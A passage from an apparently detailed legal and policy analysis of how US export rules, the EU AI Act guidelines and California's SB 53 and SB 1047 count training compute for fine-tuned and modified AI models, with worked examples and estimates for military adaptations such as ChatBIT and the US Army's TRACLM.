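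The biological threshold probably didn't cover an obvious kind of modification. Suppose someone starts with a general language model that took 10^25 operations to train and uses another 10^23 to train it on DNA sequences. Training on the sequences accounts for only about 1% of the total compute, so the model's training data isn't mainly biological. The ordinary threshold of 10^26 then applies, and the model is far below it.

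The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first collected this information in January 2024, through a mandatory survey of companies it had identified as likely developers. In September 2024 it proposed quarterly reporting, which would have required companies, organisations and individuals in the United States to notify BIS if they were conducting, or planned to conduct within six months, "any AI model training run" of more than 10^26 operations. BIS would then have asked about their training plans and safety tests, who held the model weights, and how they protected those weights. They would have had 30 days to answer.

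The proposal's threshold applied to a single training run, whereas the order's applied to a model. The difference is large for companies that modify other developers' models. A company that used 10^22 operations to fine-tune a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have had nothing to report under the proposal, because its own run was so small. Applying the threshold to each run could also have missed some large models. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would have produced a model above 10^26 without any single run of that size, unless BIS treated the two stages as one run.

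BIS might still have learned about some smaller modifications. Once a developer had reported one large run, BIS would have asked about any current or planned work on dual-use foundation models, which could include fine-tuning. The Federal Register text also required owners to report computing clusters with fast internal networks and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second, regardless of what they trained on them. At that speed, a cluster completes 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

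BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president gather information about industries that support national defence. It wanted to make sure that American arms manufacturers could obtain dual-use models and build them into products such as aircraft, missile launchers and equipment for intercepting signals. Its aim was not to monitor military uses of AI, and it hoped to encourage contractors to adapt civilian models for these products.

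BIS hadn't finalised the proposal by mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. President Trump revoked the executive order two months later, and BIS appears never to have issued a final rule. The revocation didn't change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the Act's information-gathering powers in force.

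### Cloud companies and their foreign customers

A foreign organisation that wants to fine-tune a model can rent chips from an American cloud company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule of January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required these companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. It would also have given the companies and their foreign resellers monitoring and reporting duties, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

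The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with such attacks.

How much fine-tuning this duty covered depended on what counted as training a large model. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comments on its definitions of AI terms, so the coverage could have changed before a final rule. Under a cumulative count, a cloud company would also have needed to know how much compute went into the model that a customer uploads. It normally knows how many chips the customer rents and for how long, but not the model's earlier training compute. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about nine hours on 32 H100 chips, whether the original developer used 10^24 or 10^26 operations. The cloud company would have had to ask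 which model the customer was using and then estimate that model's training compute.

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024 (Department of Commerce, 2024), and BIS doesn't appear to have issued a final rule. Trump removed the basis for the reports on AI training when he revoked Executive Order 14110. The identity checks had a separate basis in the 2021 order, which he issued at the end of his first term.

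### Export entry 4E091

American exporters classify their products under numbered entries in a government list, and exporting products under some entries requires a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, this was the first export control on AI models.

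A company would have needed a licence to send such weights to any other country or to transfer them within a foreign country. BIS expected to approve applications for 18 countries and territories it considered low-risk, such as Japan and Germany, and to refuse most others. It also exempted many transfers to companies based in those low-risk places if they met strict security conditions.

The entry counts the operations used for pre-training and for "any subsequent training, such as fine-tuning the pre-trained model", but not those used to collect and select data. In a technical note's example of a one-layer model, the compute comes to six operations per parameter for each piece of training data, which is the 6PD formula.

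Export law classifies products instead of people, so under this entry a model's weights have a single compute total, whoever did the computing. This avoids the main difficulty in California's SB 53, which is whether modifiers must count other people's operations. Suppose a closed model took 9.8 × 10^25 operations, and a business partner with a copy of the weights adds 3 × 10^24. The total is 1.01 × 10^26, so anyone who exports the modified weights needs a licence. If the closed model was already above 10^26, a modified version normally needs a licence too, however little compute the modification used.

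Anyone modifying a controlled model needed a licence only if its weights crossed a border or were transferred between parties abroad, so a company could fine-tune and use one in the United States without a licence. BIS placed no new limits on access through an API. The security conditions in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, mention APIs that customers use for fine-tuning. A foreign customer could therefore have adapted a controlled model without receiving its weights.

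The entry excludes published weights, which anyone can download. BIS argued that the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks for now, and cited small companies that had used open models to build leading translation apps. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

Note 2 to the entry also excludes any closed model trained with fewer operations than someone would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal a closed model when a better one was free. Once the number of operations needed to match the best published model passed 10^26, that number would become the effective threshold for closed models.

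### The line for models derived from published weights

Many companies download a published model, train it further and keep the result private. BIS didn't want to require export licences for ordinary work of this kind, so Note 1 to the entry also excludes models derived from published ones, unless the additional training was very large. Lawyers disagree about how large it had to be.

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gives the limit as 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* and ArentFox Schiff both give 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25%, but Perkins Coie measures the 25% against the total training operations, while ArentFox Schiff measures it against the operations used to train the most advanced open model.

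Under Note 1, the entry controls a derived model only if its additional training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25% of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. WilmerHale's figures don't appear in this note, though the entry mentions ten percent in a provision on synthetic data. BIS gave the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25 in the rule's introduction, but the entry is the operative text, so 2.5 × 10^25 is the better figure.

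The text is less clear about the percentage because the entry has two notes numbered 2: a technical note that defines "operations" as those used for all of a model's training, and the note on matching the best published model. Perkins Coie's answer fits the technical note, and ArentFox Schiff's roughly fits the other.

The word "defined" favours Perkins Coie, because the technical note is a definition and the other note isn't. But three other points favour ArentFox Schiff:

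- Notes 1 and 2 are next to each other in the same list, while the technical notes have their own heading. In its introduction, BIS also uses "Note 2 to the ECCN" (the entry number) for the note on published models.
- On Perkins Coie's reading, the fixed figure would do nothing if the total includes the additional training. The entry covers only models with a total of at least 10^26 operations, and 25% of that is already 2.5 × 10^25.
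- Elsewhere in the rule, BIS let approved data-centre operators abroad fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the training operations "of the original AI model". It could have used the same words in Note 1 if it had meant the original model there.

The limit is therefore best read as 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the figure in the note on published models, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff's summary is close but not exact, because the note refers to the operations that someone would need to match the best published model with efficient methods, which may be fewer than the model's developer actually used.

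The table compares the limits on additional training for a company that starts from the best published model, assuming its developer used the most efficient methods.

| Reading | Original took 8 × 10^25 | Original took 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the entry, 25% of the figure for published models | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Perkins Coie, 25% of the total | 2.7 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^25 |
| Introduction to the rule | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
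| WilmerHale | 10^25 | About 2 × 10^25 |

If a company added 2.2 × 10^25 operations to the smaller of these models, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26. The exclusion would apply under the text of the entry, so the company could export the weights without a licence. If BIS had followed the figure in its introduction, the company would need a licence.

BIS said it wanted to protect people who trained an open model with "a relatively small amount" of additional compute. But 2.5 × 10^25 operations cost about $17.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. That much compute is enough to fully fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 60 trillion tokens, more than three times the data that Alibaba used for its Qwen2.5 family.

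The 2.5 × 10^25 limit mattered only for published models that had taken more than 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train. A company that started from a smaller model would have passed 2.5 × 10^25 operations of additional training before the cumulative total reached 10^26, so the cumulative threshold determined whether the entry applied. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4 × 10^25 operations, so a modifier would have had to add another 6 × 10^25, one and a half times the original amount, before the entry applied. The rule would not have affected a foreign army that downloaded an open model, trained it on its own documents and kept it in its own country.

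### Training on another model's outputs

The entry's rules on synthetic data are stricter than those in the European Commission's guidelines. If more than 10% of a model's training operations involve unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer must count the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the developer must add the operations used to train that model.

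Suppose a company trains a small model with 5 × 10^24 operations, 40% of them on private text generated by a closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. Under the Commission's rules, the closed model's training doesn't count, so the company's total stays at about 5 × 10^24. Under entry 4E091 it does count, so the total is above 1.25 × 10^26 and the small model needs an export licence. New York's RAISE Act originally treated distillation similarly, but only above a minimum cost.

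Unlike the Commission, BIS also addressed how to count compute when a developer trains a new model on data from several existing models. If two of those models are fine-tuned versions of the same original, the developer counts the original training only once. If the models are closed and unrelated, the developer counts only the one with the most training compute.

Most fine-tuning would have stayed below the 10% minimum, assuming the percentage is measured against the model's whole training. If a company adds 10^24 operations to a model trained with 4 × 10^25, the new training is about 2% of the total. Even if all the new data came from a closed model, the company wouldn't have had to count the closed model's training.

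Larger modifications are harder to classify. If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations and a company adds 5 × 10^24 using private data from a closed model that took 1.2 × 10^26, the added training is 14% of the original and added training combined. The cumulative total, including the closed model, is about 1.55 × 10^26. The exclusion for derived models depends on the *additional* training. It applies if that means only the company's own 5 × 10^24, but if it includes the closed model's training, the company is far over the limit. The entry is unclear on which meaning applies, and the company would probably not know how much compute its supplier had used.

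### Weights made and modified abroad

BIS extended the entry to some weights that foreign companies produce outside the United States. It reasoned that nobody could train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that most of these chips depend on American technology. If a foreign data centre used chips subject to US export controls, the weights produced there were also subject to those controls.

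Under a note to this provision, the foreign-made items in entry 4E091 include any that someone has trained further or altered, for example by fine-tuning or quantization. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer digits so that the model runs on smaller or cheaper hardware. It can change almost every weight while using very little compute.

The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in the introduction to the rule that the note is meant to stop companies from removing a model from US jurisdiction by training it further on chips that US rules don't control. This purpose is narrower than the note's wording, which, read alone, might seem to cover any fine-tuned foreign model, whatever its size. For example, a foreign company could train a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on controlled chips and then fine-tune it on uncontrolled ones. Without the note, the company might argue that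 the uncontrolled chips had produced a new set of weights outside US jurisdiction. ArentFox Schiff reads the note the same way.

The note has no minimum amount of compute, so it covers a few hours of fine-tuning as well as a long training run. This is sensible for a copy of a closed model, since the modified version still has nearly all the capabilities BIS wanted to control. The note doesn't bring smaller models into the entry or override the exclusion for published weights.

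### The federal position in late 2026

The control on model weights never took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and would replace it, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025). As a result, exporters never had to decide which "Note 2" BIS had meant. In November 2026 BIS replaced the rule with its interim rule on remote access to chips.

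The new rule's threshold of 12 million units of processing performance measures chip capacity, so it applies equally whether customers use the chips for pre-training or fine-tuning. Perkins Coie equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which makes 12 million about 760 chips. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, enough to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens more than 20,000 times. A customer that only wants to adapt existing models would rarely need to exceed the threshold.

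Other export controls depend on whether the buyer is a foreign military or intelligence service, and don't involve counting training operations.

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress hasn't passed, would set a federal threshold for developers. If the final version doesn't say whose computing operations someone who modifies an existing model must count, federal regulators could face the same question as California regulators.

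The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary, so it doesn't legally require the signatories, or anyone who modifies their models, to count compute. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

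Until the New York and Illinois laws take effect, California's SB 53 appears to be the only American law in force that counts fine-tuning compute.

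## The same modifications tested against every rule

The table tests five hypothetical modifications against the compute thresholds in the European Commission's guidelines, SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the rescinded export entry 4E091. In each one, an outsider further trains another company's general-purpose model and offers the result to customers in the EU and California. New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53's method of counting, so their laws should usually give the same results.

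"Above" means the outsider would have a provider's or developer's duties, or would need a licence to export the weights. The EU has two columns because its threshold changes if the outsider doesn't know and can't estimate the original model's training compute.

| Modification | Original | Added | EU, original compute known | EU, original compute unknown | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Entry 4E091 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
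| Small fine-tune | 1.6 × 10^23 | 3.9 × 10^18 | Below | Below | Not covered | Below | Below |
| A trillion more tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.2 × 10^23 | Below | Above | Not covered | Below | Below |
| Total just over 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below one third | Above | Not covered | Below | Below |
| Heavy reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Above | Above | Not covered | Below | Below |
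| Addition to a frontier model | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^25 | Below | Above | Above | Depends whose compute counts | Depends whether the original is published |

### A small fine-tune

A company trains a 13-billion-parameter model on another 50 million tokens. By the 6PD formula, this takes 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP, or about 20 minutes on eight H100 chips at 40% utilisation. If the original developer trained the model on 2 trillion tokens, as Meta did for Llama 2, the modification uses one forty-thousandth of the original training compute.

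The result is the same whether or not the company knows how much compute was used to train the original model. The EU's fallback threshold for an ordinary model, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is about 8,500 times the compute used for the modification. Even if the Commission added repeated runs together, the company could repeat the modification every day for about 23 years before reaching the threshold.

### When the original compute is unknown

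Another company trains a 70-billion-parameter model on a trillion more tokens, which takes 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The original developer used 15 trillion tokens, so the new training uses about 7% as much compute as the original. But if the company can't find or estimate the original figure, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies. The new training is almost 13 times that threshold, so the company would be a provider only because it lacked the original figure.

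A company could also reach this result by mistaking the fallback figures for the general thresholds, a common error that appears in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

The fallback should rarely matter for an open model, because a rough minimum for the number of original training tokens is enough to make the comparison. A trillion new tokens is less than one third of the original number if the developer used more than 3 trillion. The Commission's annex gives token counts of 3.3 trillion to 36 trillion for six language models, all with fewer than 4 billion parameters. A recent 70-billion-parameter model trained on fewer than 3 trillion tokens would be unusual, although Llama 2 was one. The Commission doesn't, however, say that a minimum is acceptable as an estimate.

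An outsider may not know a closed model's parameter count or how many tokens it was trained on. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* discusses requiring original developers to prevent fine-tuning above a compute threshold. Original developers know their own training compute, so they could easily check whether customers who fine-tune through an API exceed the threshold. They couldn't do this for weights that somebody has already downloaded.

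A company that doesn't know the original model's compute may also not know whether the model has systemic risk, and therefore which fallback applies. The fallback for a model with systemic risk is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times the fallback for an ordinary model. The trillion-token modification falls between the two, so it would make the company a provider if the original was an ordinary model, but not if it was a model with systemic risk.

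### Who answers for a total above 10^25

Suppose an outsider adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The addition is 31% of the original compute, just under one third, but the total is 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, above the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

The original developer doesn't owe systemic-risk duties, because its own model stays at 8 × 10^24 FLOP under the European Commission's lifecycle rule. The outsider isn't a provider under the one-third criterion, so if the Commission applied that criterion alone, nobody would owe those duties for the modified model.

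The Act itself suggests the opposite. It presumes that any general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute is above 10^25, and the Commission's annex includes in that total the compute used to produce any existing weights the model is built from. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), which predates the guidelines, also concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards this threshold. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market under their own name. If the modified version is a new model, the outsider fits that definition.

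The modified model counts as new if the modification significantly changed the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission could argue that moving a model into the class that the law presumes to have high-impact capabilities is a significant change. The outsider could reply that the Commission's April 2025 draft had a rule for this situation, which the final guidelines left out. The Commission's argument seems slightly stronger, because systemic risk is part of its legal test and the one-third criterion is only an indication. The Commission could also designate the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative, but it would still need to identify a provider to carry out the duties.

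A cautious outsider would notify the Commission and contest the classification at the same time. The outsider would have a reasonable case. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises over time. The Commission also considers how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. This model is only 5% over, and Meta used almost four times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The outsider would still have to meet the duties until the Commission agreed.

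An error in the estimates could change the answer, even if it were only a quarter of the size the Commission tolerates. If the original model took 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 8 × 10^24, the addition would be more than a third of the original compute and the outsider would be a provider.

### More reinforcement learning than original training

Another outsider starts with a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning. This is nine times the threshold of one third of the original compute, so the outsider becomes a provider. It then has to check the total. Because that is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, its model is presumed to have systemic risk, even though the original wasn't.

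The outsider might be able to avoid this result by using the narrower definition for models without systemic risk, which covers only the updates to the weights. At 2P operations to write a token and 6P to train on it, a developer who trains on a fraction k of the tokens that the model writes spends this share of the run on updates:

6k / (2 + 6k)

The updates take less than 10^24 FLOP, a third of the original compute, when this share is below one ninth, which happens when k is less than 1/24. A developer who discarded 96% of the model's attempts could therefore claim to be below the one-third threshold, even though the cumulative total was still 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission would probably resist this claim, since adding three times the original compute is hardly a minor modification, but its definitions don't rule it out.

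None of the American rules applies, because the total is about an eighth of 10^26. A company can modify a model this heavily and sell it in California without publishing anything under SB 53.

### An addition to a frontier model

In the last example, an outsider adds 4 × 10^25 FLOP to a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The addition alone is four times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but it is only 20% of the original compute, so the outsider isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. If the outsider couldn't find or estimate the original figure, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would apply, and the outsider would have the full systemic-risk duties.

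SB 1047 would have made the outsider the developer of a new covered model. The addition is above the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and would cost about $28 million at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which is over the $10 million minimum. But the threshold applied only if the original was a covered model, which required its compute to cost more than $100 million. At the same prices, it cost $140 million. If prices had been 30% lower when the original developer began training, the original wouldn't have been a covered model and the fine-tuning threshold wouldn't have applied.

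The outsider might also have argued that reinforcement learning wasn't fine-tuning. The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". In reinforcement learning, much of the data is the model's own attempts, which might not seem "additional". This argument looks weak, because the model does train on those attempts and they weren't in the original training data.

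Under SB 53, the result depends on whose compute counts, which is unresolved. The outsider's total is 2.4 × 10^26 operations if it must include the original training run, which makes it a frontier developer, and 4 × 10^25 if it counts only its own compute. President Biden's executive order was also unclear. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* points out that the order didn't specify how to treat fine-tuning.

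Entry 4E091 would have required an export licence if the original model was closed. For a published original, the limit on additional training was the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model. The outsider's 4 × 10^25 operations would have been within that limit only if the number needed was at least 1.6 × 10^26. If the original was the best published model, the outsider wouldn't have needed a licence if efficient methods could have matched it with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but would have needed one at 1.5 × 10^26. Perkins Coie read the limit as a quarter of the total, or 6 × 10^25, which would have made a licence unnecessary in both cases.

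An outsider would have struggled to work out how much compute was needed to match another model. According to the Federal Register text, the outsider could have relied on published government guidance or asked BIS to classify its model. According to the same text, the amount shouldn't fall as training methods improve, so the invention of a more efficient method wouldn't by itself have put an outsider over the limit.

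### Several outsiders in turn

Several outsiders can modify a model one after another, each staying below the one-third threshold, while the total compute they spend grows without limit. How fast that total can grow depends on what the European Commission means by "the original model", which the guidelines don't define.

It could mean the version that each outsider receives. If the first model took C operations and each of n outsiders adds just under a third of what it receives, the final total is just under

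C × (4/3)^n

It could also mean the first developer's model, whatever has happened to it since. Each outsider can then add just under C/3, and the final total is just under

C × (1 + n/3)

If the first model was trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the fifth outsider could push the total past 10^25 under the first of these formulas, and the eighth could do so under the second. None of these outsiders would be a provider under the one-third criterion, but a single company that did all of their training would be.

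The Commission could instead add up all the compute that outsiders have used to modify the model since the original version. This would stop the total from growing unnoticed, but it could turn a company that did very little into a provider. If earlier outsiders had used a third of the original model's training compute, a company that then trained the model for 20 minutes would exceed the threshold.

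The guidelines give some support to measuring each outsider's compute against the first developer's model. They contrast a downstream modifier with "the original provider", and if nobody in the chain has become a provider, the first developer is the only one. The threshold also applies to the compute "used for the modification", which suggests counting one outsider's work and not the whole chain's. But each outsider modifies the version it receives, and the training compute of that version naturally includes every earlier update to its weights. A company in the middle of a chain can't be sure which figure to use.

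If someone in the chain does become a provider, the next outsider would presumably start from that provider's model, which would raise the threshold. After the reinforcement learning in the earlier example, the next outsider could stay under the threshold while adding almost 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than was used to train the first model.

The American rules treat chains of modifications differently. Under SB 53, outsiders would count all the earlier compute if they must include the original run, and none of it if they count only their own. Entry 4E091 counted every operation behind a set of weights, whoever carried it out, so splitting the work on a closed model would not have lowered the count. With an open model, each outsider could have published its version, and the count of additional training would have restarted at zero for the next one. Few companies would spend millions of dollars on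 a model and then give it away to help someone else avoid a licence, but a government that paid for the whole chain might.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, looks at changes in a model's behaviour instead. A test of behaviour wouldn't depend on how outsiders divided the compute between them. But the Commission would still have to choose which earlier version to compare the model with, because small changes in behaviour can add up, as small amounts of training can.

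### What happens as original models grow

Some thresholds rise and others fall as original models get larger. The table shows how much compute a single outsider can add before reaching each threshold.

| Original model | EU, one third | SB 1047 | SB 53, original run included | SB 53, outsider's compute only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | No threshold | 9.9 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No threshold | 9 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
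| 8 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 | No threshold | 2 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | None | 10^26 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^25 | None | 10^26 |

The EU's threshold rises in proportion to the original model's compute, while SB 1047's would have stayed the same. If SB 53 counts compute cumulatively, an outsider can add less before crossing the threshold as the original model's compute grows, and nothing once it reaches 10^26 FLOP. The EU's rule is then stricter than SB 53 for original models below 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and more lenient above that.

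The EU's one-third criterion is generous for the largest models. If the original model took more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an outsider can modify it with enough compute to train a frontier model from scratch, under California's definition, without becoming a provider. The Commission can still look at such a case individually, but a company relying on the criterion would expect no duties.

A relative threshold suits a regulator who wants to know whether the original developer's documents and safety tests still describe the model, while a fixed one suits a regulator more concerned about how much capability a well-funded outsider could add. The Commission could combine them by using one third of the original compute or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. BIS combined a percentage and a fixed amount in entry 4E091 but used whichever was higher.

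### The lowest threshold for an ordinary model

An ordinary model here means a general-purpose model without systemic risk. The European Commission normally recognises a general-purpose model by training compute above 10^23 FLOP. A third of that, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, is the modification threshold for a model of that size or one whose original compute is unknown. The threshold is higher for larger models with known compute.

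The lowest threshold that any of these rules normally applies to the modification of an ordinary model is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The American thresholds are all higher. For ordinary models, the lowest is entry 4E091's allowance of 2.5 × 10^25 additional operations, which mattered only if the total was at least 10^26. The special threshold for biological data in President Biden's executive order was 10^23, about three times as high as 3.3 × 10^22.

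For full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, it corresponds to

(3.3 × 10^22) / (6 × 7 × 10^10) ≈ 79 billion tokens

Those 79 billion tokens are as much text as several hundred thousand books, although a developer could reach about the same total by training on 8 billion tokens ten times. With a very small adapter, the total rises to about 119 billion tokens. Full fine-tuning of a 13-billion-parameter model takes about 430 billion tokens, because each token requires fewer operations. In reinforcement learning with the 70-billion-parameter model, 79 billion tokens is about 20 million attempts of 4,000 tokens each.

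The hardware time is the same for any size of model, as long as utilisation is the same. Eight H100 chips, which fit in a single server, perform about 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second at 40% utilisation:

(3.3 × 10^22) / (3.2 × 10^15) ≈ 10^7 seconds, or about 120 days

Reaching the threshold would take less than four days with 256 chips. The compute would cost about $23,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, which most companies could afford. Finding enough useful data would usually be harder.

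The first of three exceptions is a model that took less than 10^23 FLOP to train but can still do a wide range of tasks. The Commission would treat such a model as general-purpose. The Commission's annex includes a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. If that model qualified, the threshold for modifying it would be 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

Second, the Commission can still treat someone as a provider on much less compute, because its legal test has no minimum number of operations.

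The third exception is a model already close to a cumulative threshold. A tiny amount of further training can take it past 10^26 operations under SB 53 if the original run counts, and could have done so under entry 4E091 if the model was closed. The same can happen at the EU's threshold of 10^25 when the original developer does the training. Original models that close to either threshold are unusual, but someone who modifies one can't rely on the figure of 3.3 × 10^22.

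Measurement errors also matter near the threshold. With the 30% margin that the Commission allows, the true figure could be 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP when the estimate is 2.6 × 10^22. To be sure of staying below the threshold, a modifier would have to stop after about 94 days on the same eight chips.

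## How much compute known military adaptations used

Military adaptations of civilian models appear to use very little compute, at least where developers have published enough to estimate it. Estimates for five such projects range from about 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, and even generous assumptions give no more than about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The lowest threshold that normally applies to an ordinary model is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

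These figures are estimates. Developers usually publish the number of parameters and training records, and sometimes the chips used and the hours of training, but the length of each record is often a guess.

### ChatBIT

ChatBIT is a Chinese chatbot that answers military questions and helps analyse open-source intelligence, meaning information from public sources. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes collecting about 100,000 dialogue records online and using them to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-13B. Two of the six authors work at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, and the others are from two civilian universities.

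The known figures are the 13 billion parameters and the 100,000 records. Pomfret and Pang, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, write that Reuters could not confirm the computing power involved, so an estimate has to assume the length of a record and the number of passes over the data. With 500 tokens per record, enough for a question and a few paragraphs of answer, and three passes:

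D = 100,000 × 500 × 3 = 1.5 × 10^8 tokens

C = 6 × (1.3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

Eight H100 chips could do this in about an hour. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices the compute would cost around $8.

The original model was trained on one trillion tokens, according to *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, an analysis by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. Training on that many tokens would have taken about 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below the EU's 10^23 mark for a general-purpose model. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions.

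| Assumed tokens per record | Assumed passes | Assumed method | FLOP | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | Small adapter | 1.0 × 10^18 | 0.001% |
| 500 | 3 | Full fine-tuning | 1.2 × 10^19 | 0.015% |
| 2,000 | 10 | Full fine-tuning | 1.6 × 10^20 | 0.2% |

The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest, but no plausible estimate comes near one third of the original model's training compute. To reach one third, even with ten passes over the data, the records would have to average about 330,000 tokens each, which is longer than most novels.

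Accounts differ on which Llama model the researchers used. The Japan Times (2024) ran a version of the Reuters story that names Llama 2 13B. Zhang and colleagues call it LLaMA-13B, and the figure of one trillion tokens matches the first generation of Llama. If they used Llama 2, which Meta trained on twice as many tokens, the percentages in the table would halve.

On the researchers' own test, ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot built on the same LLaMA model. It scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, normally on a scale of 100. The gains are small, and a model can achieve them by learning military phrasing without getting more facts right. The Jamestown Foundation describes two questions that ChatBIT answered better, including one about the US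 Army Research Laboratory that Vicuna got wrong, but two examples are too few to show that ChatBIT's answers are generally better.

Pomfret and Pang write that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The Jamestown Foundation applies that figure to Vicuna, which it says "allegedly" reached it. Nobody appears to have compared ChatBIT with GPT-4 directly.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing the project down. A small dataset also isn't a strong objection by itself, because fine-tuning builds on the original model's training. Her doubt about the results still seems fair. The researchers hoped to use ChatBIT later for planning and command decisions, but they didn't say whether anyone had put it into service.

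### The US Army's TRACLM models

TRACLM is much better documented. Ruiz and Sell built three generations of the model at the US Army's Research and Analysis Center and describe them in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024). During an Army experiment in 2022, the centre used an ordinary open model to summarise documents, but the model handled military jargon poorly. The team therefore downloaded more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens of text, and trained open models on them.

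Ruiz and Sell give both the data and the chip time, so readers can check the two counting methods against each other. The token estimates below assume 200 tokens per question-and-answer pair. The chip estimates use Nvidia's rated speeds and assume 40% utilisation.

| Version and original | Published training details | FLOP from tokens | FLOP from chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1, RedPajama 3B | 80 million tokens, one pass; 16 V100s for 18 hours | 1.4 × 10^18 | 5.2 × 10^19 |
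| v2, Llama 2 7B | The same corpus, trimmed, and 52,000 pairs, five passes; 8 A40s for 8 hours | 1.9 × 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| v3, Mistral 7B | 800,000 pairs, three passes; 4 A100s for 26 hours | 2.0 × 10^19 | 4.7 × 10^19 |

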